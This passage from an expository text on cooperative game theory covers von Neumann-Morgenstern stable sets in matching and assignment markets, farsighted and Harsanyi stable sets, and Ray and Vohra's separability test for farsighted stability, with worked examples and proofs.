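Assigning payoffs to the outsiders one at a time may no longer work, so we treat them as players in a smaller game. In this game, a group T of outsiders can get whatever it could get by teaming up with some members of S and giving them their part of a. Suppose T can get a certain payoff by teaming up with a group Q that is only part of S. Ordinal convexity, applied to S and T ∪ Q, implies that either Q can secure its part of a by itself or T can get the same payoff by teaming up with all of S. We have ruled out the first possibility, so T never does better by teaming up with only part of S.

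The smaller game is therefore also ordinal convex, at least if a coalition that lowers one member's payoff can always raise the others'. By Greenberg's theorem, its core is nonempty. Any payoff in that core, combined with a, is in the core of the original game and dominates y through S.

### Marriage markets

In a marriage market, or one-to-one matching market, each firm hires at most one worker. Firms and workers rank each other without ties, and anyone may prefer to stay unmatched. This is an NTU game in which each pair can secure exactly one payoff vector. Gale and Shapley proved in 1962 that the core is never empty, but it is not always a stable set.

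Ehlers (2005, published 2007), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Matching Problems*, showed that every stable set of a one-to-one matching market contains the core, and that the same people are unmatched in all of its matchings. A stable set is also a lattice, so giving each firm the partner it prefers from any two matchings in the set produces another matching in the set. These results do not extend to markets in which a firm can hire several workers. Wako (2010), in *A polynomial-time algorithm to find von Neumann-Morgenstern stable matchings in marriage games*, proved that every marriage market has exactly one stable set and gave a fast method for finding it.

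Lucero Quevedo, Manasero and colleagues (2026), in *A characterization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set in matching markets*, describe this set more directly. They delete certain firm–worker pairs, which they identify with two standard matching procedures, and show that the stable set is the core of the remaining market. They illustrate this with an example from Wako:

| Firm | Ranking of workers | Worker | Ranking of firms |
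|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, D, A, C | A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | C, A, B, D | B | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 3 | C, B, A, D | C | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| 4 | D, B, C, A | D | 3, 1, 4, 2 |

The stable set contains five matchings, of which the first three form the core.

| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Pair that objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | C | A | B | None |
| A | C | D | B | None |
| A | B | D | C | None |
| D | B | A | C | Firm 2 and worker A |
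| B | C | A | D | Firm 3 and worker B |

In the fourth matching, firm 2 and worker A would rather be matched to each other than to their partners, and nobody else has an objection. Only a matching that pairs them can dominate it, and none of the five matchings pairs them. The same holds for firm 3 and worker B in the fifth matching. If we delete these two pairs from the market, all five matchings are in the core.

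As in earlier examples, the stable set can depend on which outcomes count as possible. *von Neumann-Morgenstern farsightedly stable sets in two-sided matching*, by Mauleon, Vannetelbosch and Vergote, discusses Ehlers's example of a market with three men and three women. The core contains one matching. In each of two other matchings, everyone on one side has their first choice and everyone on the other would rather be single. If those two matchings count as possible, the only stable set contains all three matchings. If we allow only matchings in which everyone does at least as well as they would alone, the core matching is a stable set by itself.

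### Assignment games

If matched partners can divide their earnings freely, the market becomes a TU game called an assignment game. Each seller has one item, each buyer wants one, and each pair would earn a given amount by trading. Shapley and Shubik proved that the core of an assignment game is never empty. When Raghavan and Sudhölter surveyed the field in *On Assignment Games*, it was still unknown whether these games always have a stable set.

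If the table is arranged so that the best matching lies on the diagonal, the core is stable exactly when each diagonal entry is the largest in its row and column. Solymosi and Raghavan proved this in 2001, and Atay (2017) gave another proof. The condition is necessary because a stable core must contain the payoff that gives every seller the full value of their trade and every buyer 0. Core payoffs divide the value of each trade between the two partners, so none gives a seller more than this payoff does. Every objection needs a seller, so the core cannot dominate it. This payoff is in the core only if each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. The payoff that gives buyers everything leads to the same condition on columns.

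Suppose that two sellers each have an identical item and one buyer will pay up to 1 for either. The core contains only (0, 0, 1), which gives the buyer everything, because any seller who asks for more can be undercut. This core is not stable. It does not dominate (0.5, 0, 0.5), since neither seller prefers (0, 0, 1). But the payoffs

(t, 0, 1 − t), for t between 0 and 1,

form a stable set. Any imputation that gives seller 2 something leaves seller 1 and the buyer with less than 1, and they can both gain by trading. Within the set, seller 1 gains only what the buyer loses. Another stable set has the sellers' roles reversed.

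Núñez and Rafels (2013), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions in the assignment market*, settled the open problem by proving that a similar construction always produces a stable set. They fix a best matching and start with the core. They then set some players aside with the full value of their trades, provided that this does not reduce the total, and add the core payoffs of the game among the remaining players. The result is the only stable set in which money passes only between matched partners.

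Bednay (2017), in *A characterization of stable sets in assignment games*, gave another existence proof and described all the stable sets. Each is connected and contains a payoff that gives every buyer 0 and another that gives every seller 0. The guarantee is for two-sided markets. Atay and Núñez, in *A note on the relationship between the core and stable sets*, found that the same construction can fail in three-sided markets.

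### Unique stable sets larger than the core

A TU game can have exactly one stable set even if its core is not stable. Lucas (1967), in *A Counterexample in Game Theory*, found a five-player example, which refuted two conjectures that Shapley had stated in 1953. The following values produce a game of this kind:

- All five players earn 2.
- {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,3,5} and {2,4,5} earn 1 each.
- Any other coalition earns only what these coalitions inside it could earn separately.

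In the core, players 1 and 2 must get at least 1 between them, and so must players 3 and 4. That uses up the whole 2, so player 5 gets 0. The two remaining coalitions then each need 1 from the four other players, so the core payoffs are

(t, 1 − t, 1 − t, t, 0), for t between 0 and 1.

If players 1 and 2 together get less than 1 in some imputation, we can choose t so that both get more in the core, so the core dominates that imputation. The same holds for players 3 and 4. The remaining imputations give exactly 1 to each pair and form a square with the core as a diagonal. None of them dominates another, because the two members of a pair cannot both gain and player 5 always gets 0.

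A stable set contains the core, so it cannot contain anything outside the square. No point in the stable set can then dominate a point of the square, so the stable set must contain the whole square. For example, it contains (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), although players 2, 4 and 5 get nothing there and could earn 1 together. If they did, players 1 to 4 would have less than 2 in total, and the core would dominate the new outcome.

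Lucas (1969), in *Games with Unique Solutions That Are Nonconvex*, gives an eight-player game whose only stable set consists of the core and four three-dimensional cubes. An average of payoffs in this set can fall outside it, so a unique stable set need not be convex.

### Why one payoff is almost never enough

A single payoff cannot be a stable set in any TU game with a surplus to share, because it fails to dominate some of the imputations close to it. For example, suppose two players can share 1 and get 0 apart. If (0.5, 0.5) alone were a stable set, it would have to dominate (0.6, 0.4). But only player 2 prefers (0.5, 0.5), and player 2 can secure only 0 alone. Any other division fails in the same way.

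This problem does not arise in the marriage market with three couples because there are no payoffs close to the core matching. When players can divide a surplus freely, there are always payoffs close by. Player 2 could still get from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) in two moves, by first walking out, which leaves both players with 0, and then agreeing to an equal split, which both prefer to 0. One-step dominance does not count this sequence of moves.

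## Defining farsighted moves

Farsighted players judge a move by where it eventually leads, so they may temporarily accept a worse outcome. A definition must specify which chains of moves count and what a coalition can do to everyone else when it moves. The coalition's power over others largely determines which payoffs are stable.

### Harsanyi's objection

Suppose three players together can choose (5, 0, 0) or (2, 2, 2). Players 2 and 3 can get 1 each as a pair, and every other coalition gets 0. The players may also split up, so the outcomes are states. Under one-step dominance, the only stable set contains (5, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2). Players 2 and 3 can object to (5, 0, 0) by leaving and taking 1 each. But all three players prefer (2, 2, 2) to the result, (0, 1, 1), so (0, 1, 1) is outside the stable set and doesn't exclude (5, 0, 0).

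This is a poor reason for players 2 and 3 to stay. If they leave and the grand coalition then replaces their new arrangement with (2, 2, 2), they get 2 each instead of nothing.

John Harsanyi criticised the usual defence of stable sets in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* (1974). According to that defence, if a coalition S replaces a payoff u in the set with u′, another payoff u″ in the set dominates u′, so the gain is only temporary. Harsanyi replied that S may propose u′ just to bring about u″. The defence works only if some member of S doesn't prefer u″ to u.

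Harsanyi considered two ways to take this into account. In the first, each coalition in a chain must gain both immediately and at the end. Players 2 and 3 meet this condition because their payoffs rise from 0 to 1 and then to 2. In the second, which Harsanyi discussed briefly, players may accept a temporary cut if they expect a higher final payoff, as player 2 does in the two-move route to an equal split at the end of the previous section. The definitions below use the second.

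### Chains of moves

In 1994, Chwe, in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, stated the idea for a very general setting, in which a coalition considers that others may react to its move, that still others may react to them, and so on. Outcome y farsightedly dominates outcome x if there are outcomes x₀, x₁, …, xₘ, starting with x₀ = x and ending with xₘ = y, and coalitions S₁, …, Sₘ such that, at every step k:

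1. Sₖ can change xₖ₋₁ into xₖ.
2. Every member of Sₖ gets more in y than in xₖ₋₁.

Each coalition compares its payoffs just before it moves to its payoffs at the end of the chain. The payoffs in between don't matter. A player may move several times with different partners. One-step dominance is the case where the chain has a single move.

A farsighted version of a stable set uses the same two requirements as before, with this new relation in place of one-step dominance. In the example, (2, 2, 2) now dominates (5, 0, 0) through the chain

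(5, 0, 0) → (0, 1, 1) → (2, 2, 2),

in which players 2 and 3 move first and the grand coalition moves second. The two payoffs can no longer be in the same stable set, and (2, 2, 2) is stable by itself.

This answers Harsanyi's objection in general. Suppose a coalition S can profit by moving from u to u′ because u″, a member of the set, then follows. We can put S's move at the front of the chain from u′ to u″, so u″ farsightedly dominates u, and internal stability does not allow both in the set.

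A chain shows only that the players could get from x to y. Each coalition relies on later ones to play their parts, but the definition doesn't require that those coalitions have no better move. Chwe also proposed a more cautious solution, the largest consistent set, in which a coalition does not move if even one possible continuation would leave some member no better off. This set excludes very little. In a TU game with four or more players in which any two separate coalitions gain by merging, it contains every imputation, according to *Farsighted coalitional stability in TU-games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2008).

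### When a mover sets everyone's payoff

The first requirement needs a definition of what a coalition "can change". In Harsanyi's framework, the outcomes are imputations, and a coalition S can replace the current imputation with any imputation y if S can secure its own part of y. The move also determines the payoffs of everyone outside S.

Letting a coalition S choose outsiders' payoffs is harmless under one-step dominance, which ignores those payoffs. In a chain of moves, outsiders' payoffs determine who wants to move next, so S can choose them to provoke the moves it wants. We call a set that is stable under this rule a Harsanyi stable set.

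These sets almost always exist. Take a TU game with a surplus to share, in which at least one coalition smaller than the grand coalition earns more than its members could earn separately. Béal and colleagues proved that each Harsanyi stable set then contains exactly one imputation u, and that u qualifies whenever there is a coalition S, smaller than the grand coalition, such that

- every member of S gets more in u than they could earn alone, and
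- S can secure its part of u, so its members get at most v(S) between them.

If no smaller coalition has a surplus, the set of all imputations is the only Harsanyi stable set.

To see why such a u is stable, start from any other imputation. Some player j gets less there than in u. Then u dominates that imputation through three moves:

1. Player j leaves with what j can earn alone, and hands the whole surplus to some other member of S, whom we can call i.
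2. A member of S other than i leaves, and hands the surplus to a player outside S. Now everyone in S has only what they could earn alone.
3. S forms, takes its part of u, and sets the outsiders' payoffs to their parts of u.

Every mover gets more in u than before their move. For example, Diamantoudi and Xue showed that in Lucas's ten-player game, two moves are enough to get from any other imputation to the one that pays each odd player 0.8 and each even player 0.2. First, a player who gets less than they would in that imputation leaves, takes 0, and sets everyone else's payoff to 5/9. The five odd players then have at most 5/9 each, so they form their coalition, which earns 4, and take 0.8 each. Under Harsanyi's first version, in which each mover must gain immediately, Diamantoudi and Xue found that the same game has exactly one stable set, which contains the whole core and some other imputations.

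The theorem also rules out any other Harsanyi stable set. When an imputation u dominates another through a chain of moves, the grand coalition can't make the last move, because no imputation gives every player more than another does. The last mover is therefore a smaller coalition that can secure its part of u and whose members all gain. So u meets both conditions, and by the argument above it dominates every other imputation and can't share a stable set with any of them.

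*An Existence Result for Farsighted Stable Sets of Games in Characteristic Function Form* (Bhattacharya and Brosi, 2011) extends the existence result to NTU games. It assumes only that the set of payoffs giving each player at least what they get alone is bounded, which excludes very few games.

Existence is this easy to obtain because one player who leaves can take away everyone else's payoff and choose who receives it. Players who were doing well and would have refused to take part in the chain then have no reason to refuse. The final coalition doesn't need the outsiders' agreement either, since it sets their payoffs too.

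The conditions on u are also easy to meet. Suppose a game is superadditive and u gives everyone more than they could earn alone. If u is outside the core, some coalition could earn more than it gets in u. The theorem requires only such a coalition, so the same objection that excludes u from the core makes u a Harsanyi stable set by itself. Béal and colleagues point out that in a superadditive game the Shapley value, which pays each player their average contribution to coalitions, is always either in the core or a Harsanyi stable set by itself. This is weaker support for the Shapley value than it may seem, because many other payoffs also qualify.

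Ray and Vohra note that a Harsanyi stable set can reward a player who contributes nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 can share 1, and player 3 adds nothing to any coalition. The imputation (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) is a Harsanyi stable set because players 1 and 2 can secure their combined 0.6. Player 3 gets the largest payoff, even though players 1 and 2 could share the whole 1 between them.

### A game in which any pair earns 3

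Ray and Vohra compare the theories in a game where three players earn 6 together, any pair earns 3, and a single player earns 0. The core contains the imputations in which nobody gets more than 3. The game is convex, so the core is the only stable set under one-step dominance. The equal division (2, 2, 2) is in the middle of the core, while (1, 1, 4) is outside it, since players 1 and 2 together get only 2 but could earn 3 as a pair.

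But (1, 1, 4) is a Harsanyi stable set. Starting from (2, 2, 2), the chain is:

| Payoffs before the move | Who moves | Payoffs after the move | What the movers get in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | Player 3 | (6, 0, 0) | 4 instead of 2 |
| (6, 0, 0) | Player 2 | (0, 0, 6) | 1 instead of 0 |
| (0, 0, 6) | Players 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 4) | 1 each instead of 0 |

Player 3 gives up 2 and hands everything to player 1. Player 2 then takes it all from player 1 and gives it back to player 3. Neither player 2 nor player 3 can earn anything alone, so it is hard to see how they could decide who receives 6. In the last move, players 1 and 2 act as a pair that can earn only 3, yet player 3 still gets 4, which is just as strange.

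The same chain works from any imputation that gives player 3 less than 4. Every other imputation except (1, 1, 4) gives player 1 or player 2 less than 1. That player can move directly to (0, 0, 6), and then players 1 and 2 together move to (1, 1, 4).

No chain can end at (2, 2, 2). The grand coalition cannot make the last move, a pair would need 4 but has only 3, and a single player would need 2 but has 0. By the theorem, the Harsanyi stable sets in this game are the imputations that give one player 3 or more and each of the others a positive amount. This excludes every payoff in the interior of the core, where everyone gets less than 3.

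Béal and colleagues give a more sympathetic example, about a bankrupt firm. It has 7 to divide among four creditors, who claim 13, 9, 21 and 4. A coalition's value is whatever is left after the other creditors have received their claims, so the first three creditors can get 3 together, all four can get 7, and any other coalition gets 0. The Shapley value is (2, 2, 2, 1). Béal and colleagues argue that a farsighted creditor 4 would not settle for 1, and would deliberately accept 0 for a while, as in the chain

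(2, 2, 2, 1) → (0, 0, 7, 0) → (0, 0, 0, 7) → (1, 1, 1, 4).

Creditor 4 moves first, then creditors 1 and 2, and then creditors 1, 2 and 3. These last three need one another, and using that dependence against them is a sensible idea. But the chain starts with creditor 4, the smallest, awarding the whole estate to someone else, which no creditor has the power to do.

### The roommate game under Harsanyi's rule

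The three-player roommate game has no stable set under one-step dominance, because (3, 2, 0), (0, 3, 2) and (2, 0, 3) dominate one another in a cycle. Bhattacharya and Brosi's theorem implies that the game has a Harsanyi stable set if we include every payoff vector that the grand coalition can't improve for all three players at once. This adds some wasteful payoff vectors, such as (0, 0, 2).

The supplement by Ray and Vohra shows how (3, 2, 0) becomes stable. The difficult starting point is (0, 3, 2), where players 2 and 3 share a room. Player 2 would not give up 3 for 2. So player 1 first "leaves" and sets player 2's payoff to 0, which gives (0, 0, 2). Players 1 and 2 then both gain by sharing a room to get (3, 2, 0).

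From (2, 0, 3), players 1 and 2 can move to (3, 2, 0) directly. Every other payoff vector gives player 1 less than 3 or player 2 less than 2. That player leaves, which sets everyone's payoff to 0, and players 1 and 2 then form a pair and move to (3, 2, 0).

The chain depends on player 1's power to affect players 2 and 3 while they are living together without player 1. If player 1's departure left them as they were, the payoffs would still be (0, 3, 2), and the chain would stop there because player 2 would still have 3.

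### States and coalitional sovereignty

Ray and Vohra's repair begins by replacing imputations with states as the outcomes. Unlike an imputation, a state can be worse for everyone than some other state, as can happen when every player is alone.

They then specify who can move where. An effectivity correspondence E lists, for every two states x and y, the coalitions E(x, y) that have the power to change x into y. The list may be empty. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, credit Rosenthal's work of 1972 with stressing the importance of such a notion. In principle E could contain anything, so they impose two conditions on it:

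- **Condition (i), for untouched coalitions.** Suppose T changes x into y, and S is a coalition in x that has no member in common with T. Then S is still a coalition in y, and its members get the same payoffs as before.
- **Condition (ii), for the moving coalition.** From any state, any coalition T can form and choose any efficient division of what it can secure. In other words, for each such division there is a state y in which T is a coalition with those payoffs, and T can change the current state into y.

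Together, these are called coalitional sovereignty. A state y farsightedly dominates x if a chain of moves permitted by E leads from x to y and every mover gets more in y than in the state it moves from. A farsighted stable set is a set of states that is internally and externally stable under this relation.

Condition (i) covers only the immediate effect of a move. Members of an untouched coalition may join the next move, but nobody can push them into it by cutting their payoffs.

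The results for the two payoffs from the game in which a pair earns 3 are now reversed. In one state, players 1 and 2 form a pair with 1.5 each and player 3 is alone with 0. Only player 3 would gain from moving to (1, 1, 4). Player 3 can't break up the pair, and its members would each drop from 1.5 to 1, so no chain leads from this state to (1, 1, 4). Therefore (1, 1, 4) is not a farsighted stable set by itself.

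On the other hand, a chain can now end at (2, 2, 2). Start from the grand coalition with payoffs (1, 1, 4):

1. Player 1 leaves, expecting to get 2 in the end. Suppose that players 2 and 3 stay together. They can earn only 3, so at least one of them now has less than 2.
2. That player leaves too, so all three are alone and have 0.
3. The grand coalition forms and chooses (2, 2, 2), which everyone prefers.

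Harsanyi's framework does not allow the last step, because (0, 0, 0) is not an imputation. The separability test in the next section confirms that (2, 2, 2) alone is a farsighted stable set.

The corrected definition needs both states and sovereignty. If we allowed states but dropped condition (i), player 3 could start from the state in which players 1 and 2 have 1.5 each and change their payoffs to (3, 0). Player 2 would leave, everyone would be alone, and the grand coalition could form with (1, 1, 4). Ray and Vohra point out that, with such moves, every efficient payoff vector that gives all players a positive payoff would be a stable set by itself. Sovereignty without states would not work either, because when a coalition leaves, the resulting payoffs are often not efficient for the whole group.

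### Players left behind

Conditions (i) and (ii) cover the moving coalition and the coalitions it doesn't touch, but they don't specify what happens to players whose partners have just left. For example, if player 3 leaves the grand coalition, the conditions leave open whether players 1 and 2 remain a pair and what each of them gets.

In the game where any two of three players can share 1, suppose players 1 and 2 get 0.5 each. If they have formed a pair, condition (i) prevents player 3 from changing their payoffs. If they are in the grand coalition and player 3 leaves, condition (i) does not prevent their payoffs from changing. If player 1 then got 1 and player 2 got 0, player 2 would be willing to join player 3 for (0, 0.5, 0.5), so player 3 would have a reason to leave. If players 1 and 2 kept 0.5 each, neither would move again, and player 3 would gain nothing by leaving.

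Ray and Vohra add an optional third rule for this purpose. When a coalition loses some of its members, the remaining members stay together, and a default function gives them new payoffs that depend on their old ones. The function must be continuous, so that small differences in the old payoffs do not cause jumps in the new ones. It must also be monotonic, meaning that the remaining members all gain, all lose without any positive payoff falling to 0, or all keep the same payoffs. In the example, players 1 and 2 can still share 1, so they keep 0.5 each.

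For simple games, in which each coalition either wins or loses, they use a weaker version. If some members leave and the rest can still win by themselves, the rest stay together and none of them is immediately worse off.

Ray and Vohra cite two other rules: Konishi and Ray let the remaining players regroup by a rule that the departing coalition does not control, while Kóczy and Lauwers let the departing coalition choose both the new groups and their payoffs. Conditions (i) and (ii) allow either rule. Hedonic games avoid much of the problem because each coalition has only one possible payoff vector, so the coalitions that form determine everyone's payoffs.

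The details of the definition can affect whether a proof is correct. Vohra and Ray (2018), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, studied chains in which no coalition could do better by interfering. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a lemma that the main theorem in the published version of their paper relies on. The lemma holds if, when a coalition breaks up, the new groups and payoffs of its remaining members do not depend on those of players who were never in it.

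### Choices to make before testing a game

A claim that a payoff is "farsightedly stable" has no definite meaning until we fix the following:

- **The outcomes.** They can be imputations or states. For states, we also need to decide whether a coalition may waste part of what it can get. Ray and Vohra's original definition rules this out, while the 2018 paper by Vohra and Ray allows it.
- **The power of a moving coalition over others.** If it can set their payoffs, the existence theorems for Harsanyi stable sets apply. If untouched coalitions keep their members and payoffs, we need the tests for farsighted stable sets.
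- **The form of a move.** Condition (ii) lets the movers form one coalition. Vohra and Ray also let them split into several coalitions in a single move.
- **The players left behind.** We need a rule for their groups and payoffs if the candidate set contains several payoffs. Ray and Vohra's test for a single payoff gives the same answer under any rule that satisfies conditions (i) and (ii).
- **What counts as a gain.** Movers may have to gain at every step or only at the end, and they may need strictly more or just no less. When any two players can share 1, player 3 can leave (0, 0.6, 0.4) for (0.3, 0, 0.7) with player 1's help, and then return to player 2 for (0, 0.2, 0.8). Player 1 starts and ends with 0, so the chain counts only if players will join a move that gains them nothing.
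- **What movers expect of one another.** The basic definition accepts any chain in which each mover ends up better off. A stricter one also requires that no mover has a better move available.

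## Testing whether a single payoff is farsightedly stable

Suppose again that two players can share 1 and each get 0 alone. Any division that gives both of them something, such as (0.6, 0.4), is a farsighted stable set by itself. From any other division, the player who gets less than in (0.6, 0.4) can leave, which gives both players 0, and then both gain by agreeing to (0.6, 0.4).

This argument fails for (1, 0). Once the players are apart, player 2 has 0 and would still have 0 after agreeing, so has no reason to agree. Player 1 cannot get 1 without player 2, who can get 0 alone. Ray and Vohra found the condition that rules out this mismatch in a game with any number of players, and proved that a single payoff is farsightedly stable exactly when it meets the condition.

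### Separable payoffs

Given a payoff u, we call a coalition self-sufficient if it can secure its part of u for its members. A coalition that can secure more also counts, since its members can throw the rest away.

An efficient payoff u is separable if, whenever some disjoint self-sufficient coalitions do not include every player, the remaining players include another self-sufficient coalition. Here u is efficient if no state, however it divides the players into coalitions, gives someone more than u does and nobody less.

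Equivalently, we can pick self-sufficient coalitions one at a time, without overlaps and in any order, and set their members aside. If u is separable, we can always continue until nobody remains. If u is efficient but not separable, some order of picking leaves a group of players who cannot secure any of their parts of u among themselves.

In the three-player game where a single player earns 0, any pair earns 3, and all three together earn 6, the payoff (2, 2, 2) is separable and (1, 1, 4) is not. At (2, 2, 2), a pair would need 4 and a single player would need 2, so only the grand coalition is self-sufficient and we cannot get stuck. At (1, 1, 4), players 1 and 2 together need only 2 and can earn 3. If we pick them first, we are left with player 3, who needs 4 but earns 0 alone.

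### The theorem and its proof

Ray and Vohra (2015, Theorem 2) proved that if u is separable, then [u], the collection of all states with payoff u, is a farsighted stable set, and that otherwise no collection of states that all have payoff u is a farsighted stable set. The theorem assumes only the two conditions of coalitional sovereignty, under which a move leaves untouched coalitions unchanged and the moving coalition can choose how to divide what it can secure.

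Suppose first that u is separable. Nobody gains by moving between two states with the same payoffs, so [u] is internally stable. For external stability, we need a chain to u from any state with different payoffs. We build this chain in two stages, measuring payoffs as Ray and Vohra do, so that each player gets 0 alone.

Some player gets less than in u, because otherwise everyone would get at least as much as in u and someone would get more, which contradicts efficiency. In the first stage, if such a player shares a coalition with others, that player leaves and stands alone. The sovereignty conditions don't determine what happens to the abandoned partners, but the proof works whatever they get. If the new payoffs are exactly u, the chain ends. Otherwise somebody again gets less than in u, and we repeat the step. Players who have left stay alone because later moves don't involve them, so each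 step adds at least one player to those who stand alone, and the stage must end. Every player who gets less than in u is then alone.

In the second stage, these players regroup. Everyone else already gets at least their payoff in u, and shares coalitions only with others who do. Those coalitions are therefore self-sufficient. By separability, the players who still get less than in u include a self-sufficient coalition, which forms and takes its part of u. If some players still remain, separability applies again with the new coalition added to the list. Once nobody remains, everyone gets at least their payoff in u, and by efficiency everyone gets exactly that. (If every player gets less than in u when this stage begins, the coalitions of any state that pays u can form one after another.)

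Just before moving, every player who moves in the chain gets less than they would in u, so the chain counts as farsighted dominance. The route from (1, 1, 4) to (2, 2, 2) in the previous section has this form, with two players leaving in turn and then all three coming together.

Suppose u is not separable. If u is not even efficient, some state gives someone more than u and nobody less. No player would start a chain from that state to u, so [u] is not externally stable.

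If u is efficient, there are disjoint self-sufficient coalitions that leave a group R containing no self-sufficient coalition. Suppose each of these coalitions forms and gives its members at least their payoffs in u, while each member of R stays alone. No member of R can secure their payoff in u alone, so the payoffs in this state differ from u.

Suppose that a chain led from this state to u. The members of the settled coalitions have nothing to gain, so the first movers all belong to R. Their move leaves the settled coalitions and their payoffs unchanged, so by the same reasoning only members of R move at any later step. They can form coalitions only with one another, and no coalition inside R can secure its part of u, so the chain cannot end at u. Therefore no state that pays u dominates the state we built, which completes the proof.

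This half of the proof depends on coalitional sovereignty. Under Harsanyi's rule, a member of R could take away the settled players' payoffs, giving them a reason to move. The smaller coalition that makes the last move under that rule can be an obstacle under sovereignty, because it can take its part of the payoff and then refuse to move again.

The theorem does not select one payoff among the separable ones. In the game where a pair earns 3, the payoffs (2.9, 2.9, 0.2) and (2, 2, 2) both pass the test, since in both every pair gets more than 3 and every single player gets more than 0. Each farsightedly dominates the other, and each is a farsighted stable set by itself. Calling the equal division farsightedly stable therefore does not mean that it is more likely than a very unequal one.

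### The procedure

To test a payoff u in a game with finitely many players:

1. Check that u is possible and efficient. Some division of the players into coalitions must let each coalition secure its part of u, and no division may give someone more and nobody less.
2. Go through all the coalitions and mark the self-sufficient ones.
3. List every family of disjoint coalitions that leaves someone over.
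4. For each family that consists only of marked coalitions, look for a marked coalition among the left-over players.

If step 4 always finds one, [u] is a farsighted stable set. If it fails for some family, u is not separable, and u cannot dominate the state in which the coalitions in that family form and the remaining players stand alone.

The number of families in step 3 depends on the Bell numbers. The Bell number B(n) is the number of ways to divide n players into coalitions. To count the families, add an imaginary player and put all the left-over players in a coalition with them. Each family then matches exactly one way to divide n + 1 players, and there are B(n + 1) of these. In B(n) of them the imaginary player is alone, which means that nobody is left over. In one, all the players are with the imaginary player, which means that the family is empty. The number of families to list is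 therefore

B(n + 1) − B(n) − 1.

For three players this is 15 − 5 − 1 = 9. For ten players it is 678,570 − 115,975 − 1 = 562,594, using the values in *Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A computer can easily go through half a million families, but the number soon becomes too large. The OEIS entry *Number of embedded coalitions in an n-person game* lists the same count with the empty family included, which is about 423 trillion for 20 players.

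We don't need to list every family, because Step 4 uses only the set of players that a family covers. For example, the families {1,2}, {3,4} and {1,3}, {2,4} leave out the same players. So for each set of players, we can check whether it divides into marked coalitions and, if so, whether the remaining players include a marked coalition. Excluding the empty set and the set of all players, there are 1,022 sets to check for ten players and about a million for 20.

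Checking the core first also saves time. Every separable payoff is in the coalition structure core, as explained below, so we can reject u as soon as we find a coalition that can make all its members better off.

Ray and Vohra note that in a superadditive game, an efficient payoff u is separable exactly when the complement of every self-sufficient coalition, meaning all the players outside it, is also self-sufficient. Superadditivity lets disjoint self-sufficient coalitions merge into one self-sufficient coalition T. If u is separable, we can keep picking disjoint self-sufficient coalitions from outside T until nobody remains, then merge them, so the complement of T is self-sufficient. Conversely, if the complement of every self-sufficient coalition is self-sufficient, any players left outside T form a self-sufficient coalition, so u is separable. It is therefore enough to compare each coalition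 with its complement, which gives 511 pairs for ten players.

If the game also has transferable utility, the comparison becomes a sum. In the core, the members of T get at least v(T), so T is self-sufficient only if they get exactly v(T). The players outside T then share v(N) − v(T), and they can secure this only if

v(T) + v(N without T) = v(N).

So a core payoff passes if this equation holds for every coalition whose members get exactly what they can earn together. Suppose three players can share 1, any pair can earn 0.6, and a single player earns 0. The equal division gives every pair 2/3, more than the 0.6 it can earn, so there is no coalition to check and the equal division is a farsighted stable set by itself. The core of this game, however, is not stable under one-step dominance. If a pair can instead earn 2/3, the equal division is the only core payoff, and it gives every pair exactly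 what it can earn. But 2/3 + 0 is less than 1, so the equation fails and no single payoff is a farsighted stable set.

### A three-player hedonic game

In a hedonic game, each coalition has one payoff vector, so we can do the test by hand. Suppose players 1 and 2 together get (3, 1), and players 1 and 3 together get (2, 1). In any other coalition, including the grand coalition, everyone gets 0. So players 2 and 3 both want to be with player 1, who prefers player 2.

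The possible payoffs are (3, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The payoff (3, 1, 0) is efficient, since only (2, 0, 1) gives player 3 more, and that payoff gives players 1 and 2 less. The game isn't superadditive, because players 1 and 2 get 0 if player 3 joins them, so we go through all nine families.

| Family | Can every coalition in it secure its part of (3, 1, 0)? | Left over | Self-sufficient coalition among them |
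|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | No, player 1 needs 3 | 2, 3 | |
| {2} | No, player 2 needs 1 | 1, 3 | |
| {3} | Yes, player 3 needs 0 | 1, 2 | {1,2} |
| {1,2} | Yes | 3 | {3} |
| {1,3} | No, player 1 gets only 2 | 2 | |
| {2,3} | No, player 2 gets 0 | 1 | |
| {1}, {2} | No | 3 | |
| {1}, {3} | No, player 1 needs 3 | 2 | |
| {2}, {3} | No, player 2 needs 1 | 1 | |

At (3, 1, 0), only two families consist of self-sufficient coalitions, and in both cases the left-over players are self-sufficient too. So (3, 1, 0) is separable, and [(3, 1, 0)] is a farsighted stable set. The payoff (2, 0, 1) is not separable, because players 1 and 2 can together secure more than their shares of it, while the left-over player 3 needs 1 and gets 0 alone.

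If player 1's payoff with player 2 falls from 3 to 2, player 1 no longer prefers one partner to the other, and the payoff in question becomes (2, 1, 0). It is still efficient and in the core. Player 3 would like to replace player 2, but player 1 would gain nothing by agreeing.

One row of the table changes. Players 1 and 3 can now secure their payoffs of 2 and 0 in (2, 1, 0), because together they get 2 and 1. This leaves player 2, who needs 1 but gets 0 alone, so (2, 1, 0) is not separable. The state it cannot dominate has players 1 and 3 together and player 2 alone. Only player 2 would gain from moving to (2, 1, 0), and player 2 cannot change the state alone.

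By the same argument with players 2 and 3 exchanged, (2, 0, 1) is not separable either, so no single payoff is a farsighted stable set. The only farsighted stable set consists of the states that pay (2, 1, 0) or (2, 0, 1). Nothing farsightedly dominates (2, 1, 0), since players 1 and 2 already get the most they can get in any state and player 3 has nobody to join. The same holds for (2, 0, 1), so every farsighted stable set must contain both. In every other state all three players get 0, and players 1 and 2 can both gain by forming a pair, so no other state can be in the set.

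The tie matters only when player 1's payoff with player 2, a, is exactly 2. If a is even slightly above 2, (a, 1, 0) is farsightedly stable by itself, and if a is below 2, (2, 0, 1) is. Ray and Vohra prove that a core payoff of a hedonic game can fail the test only if some player is indifferent between two coalitions.

### How separable payoffs relate to the core

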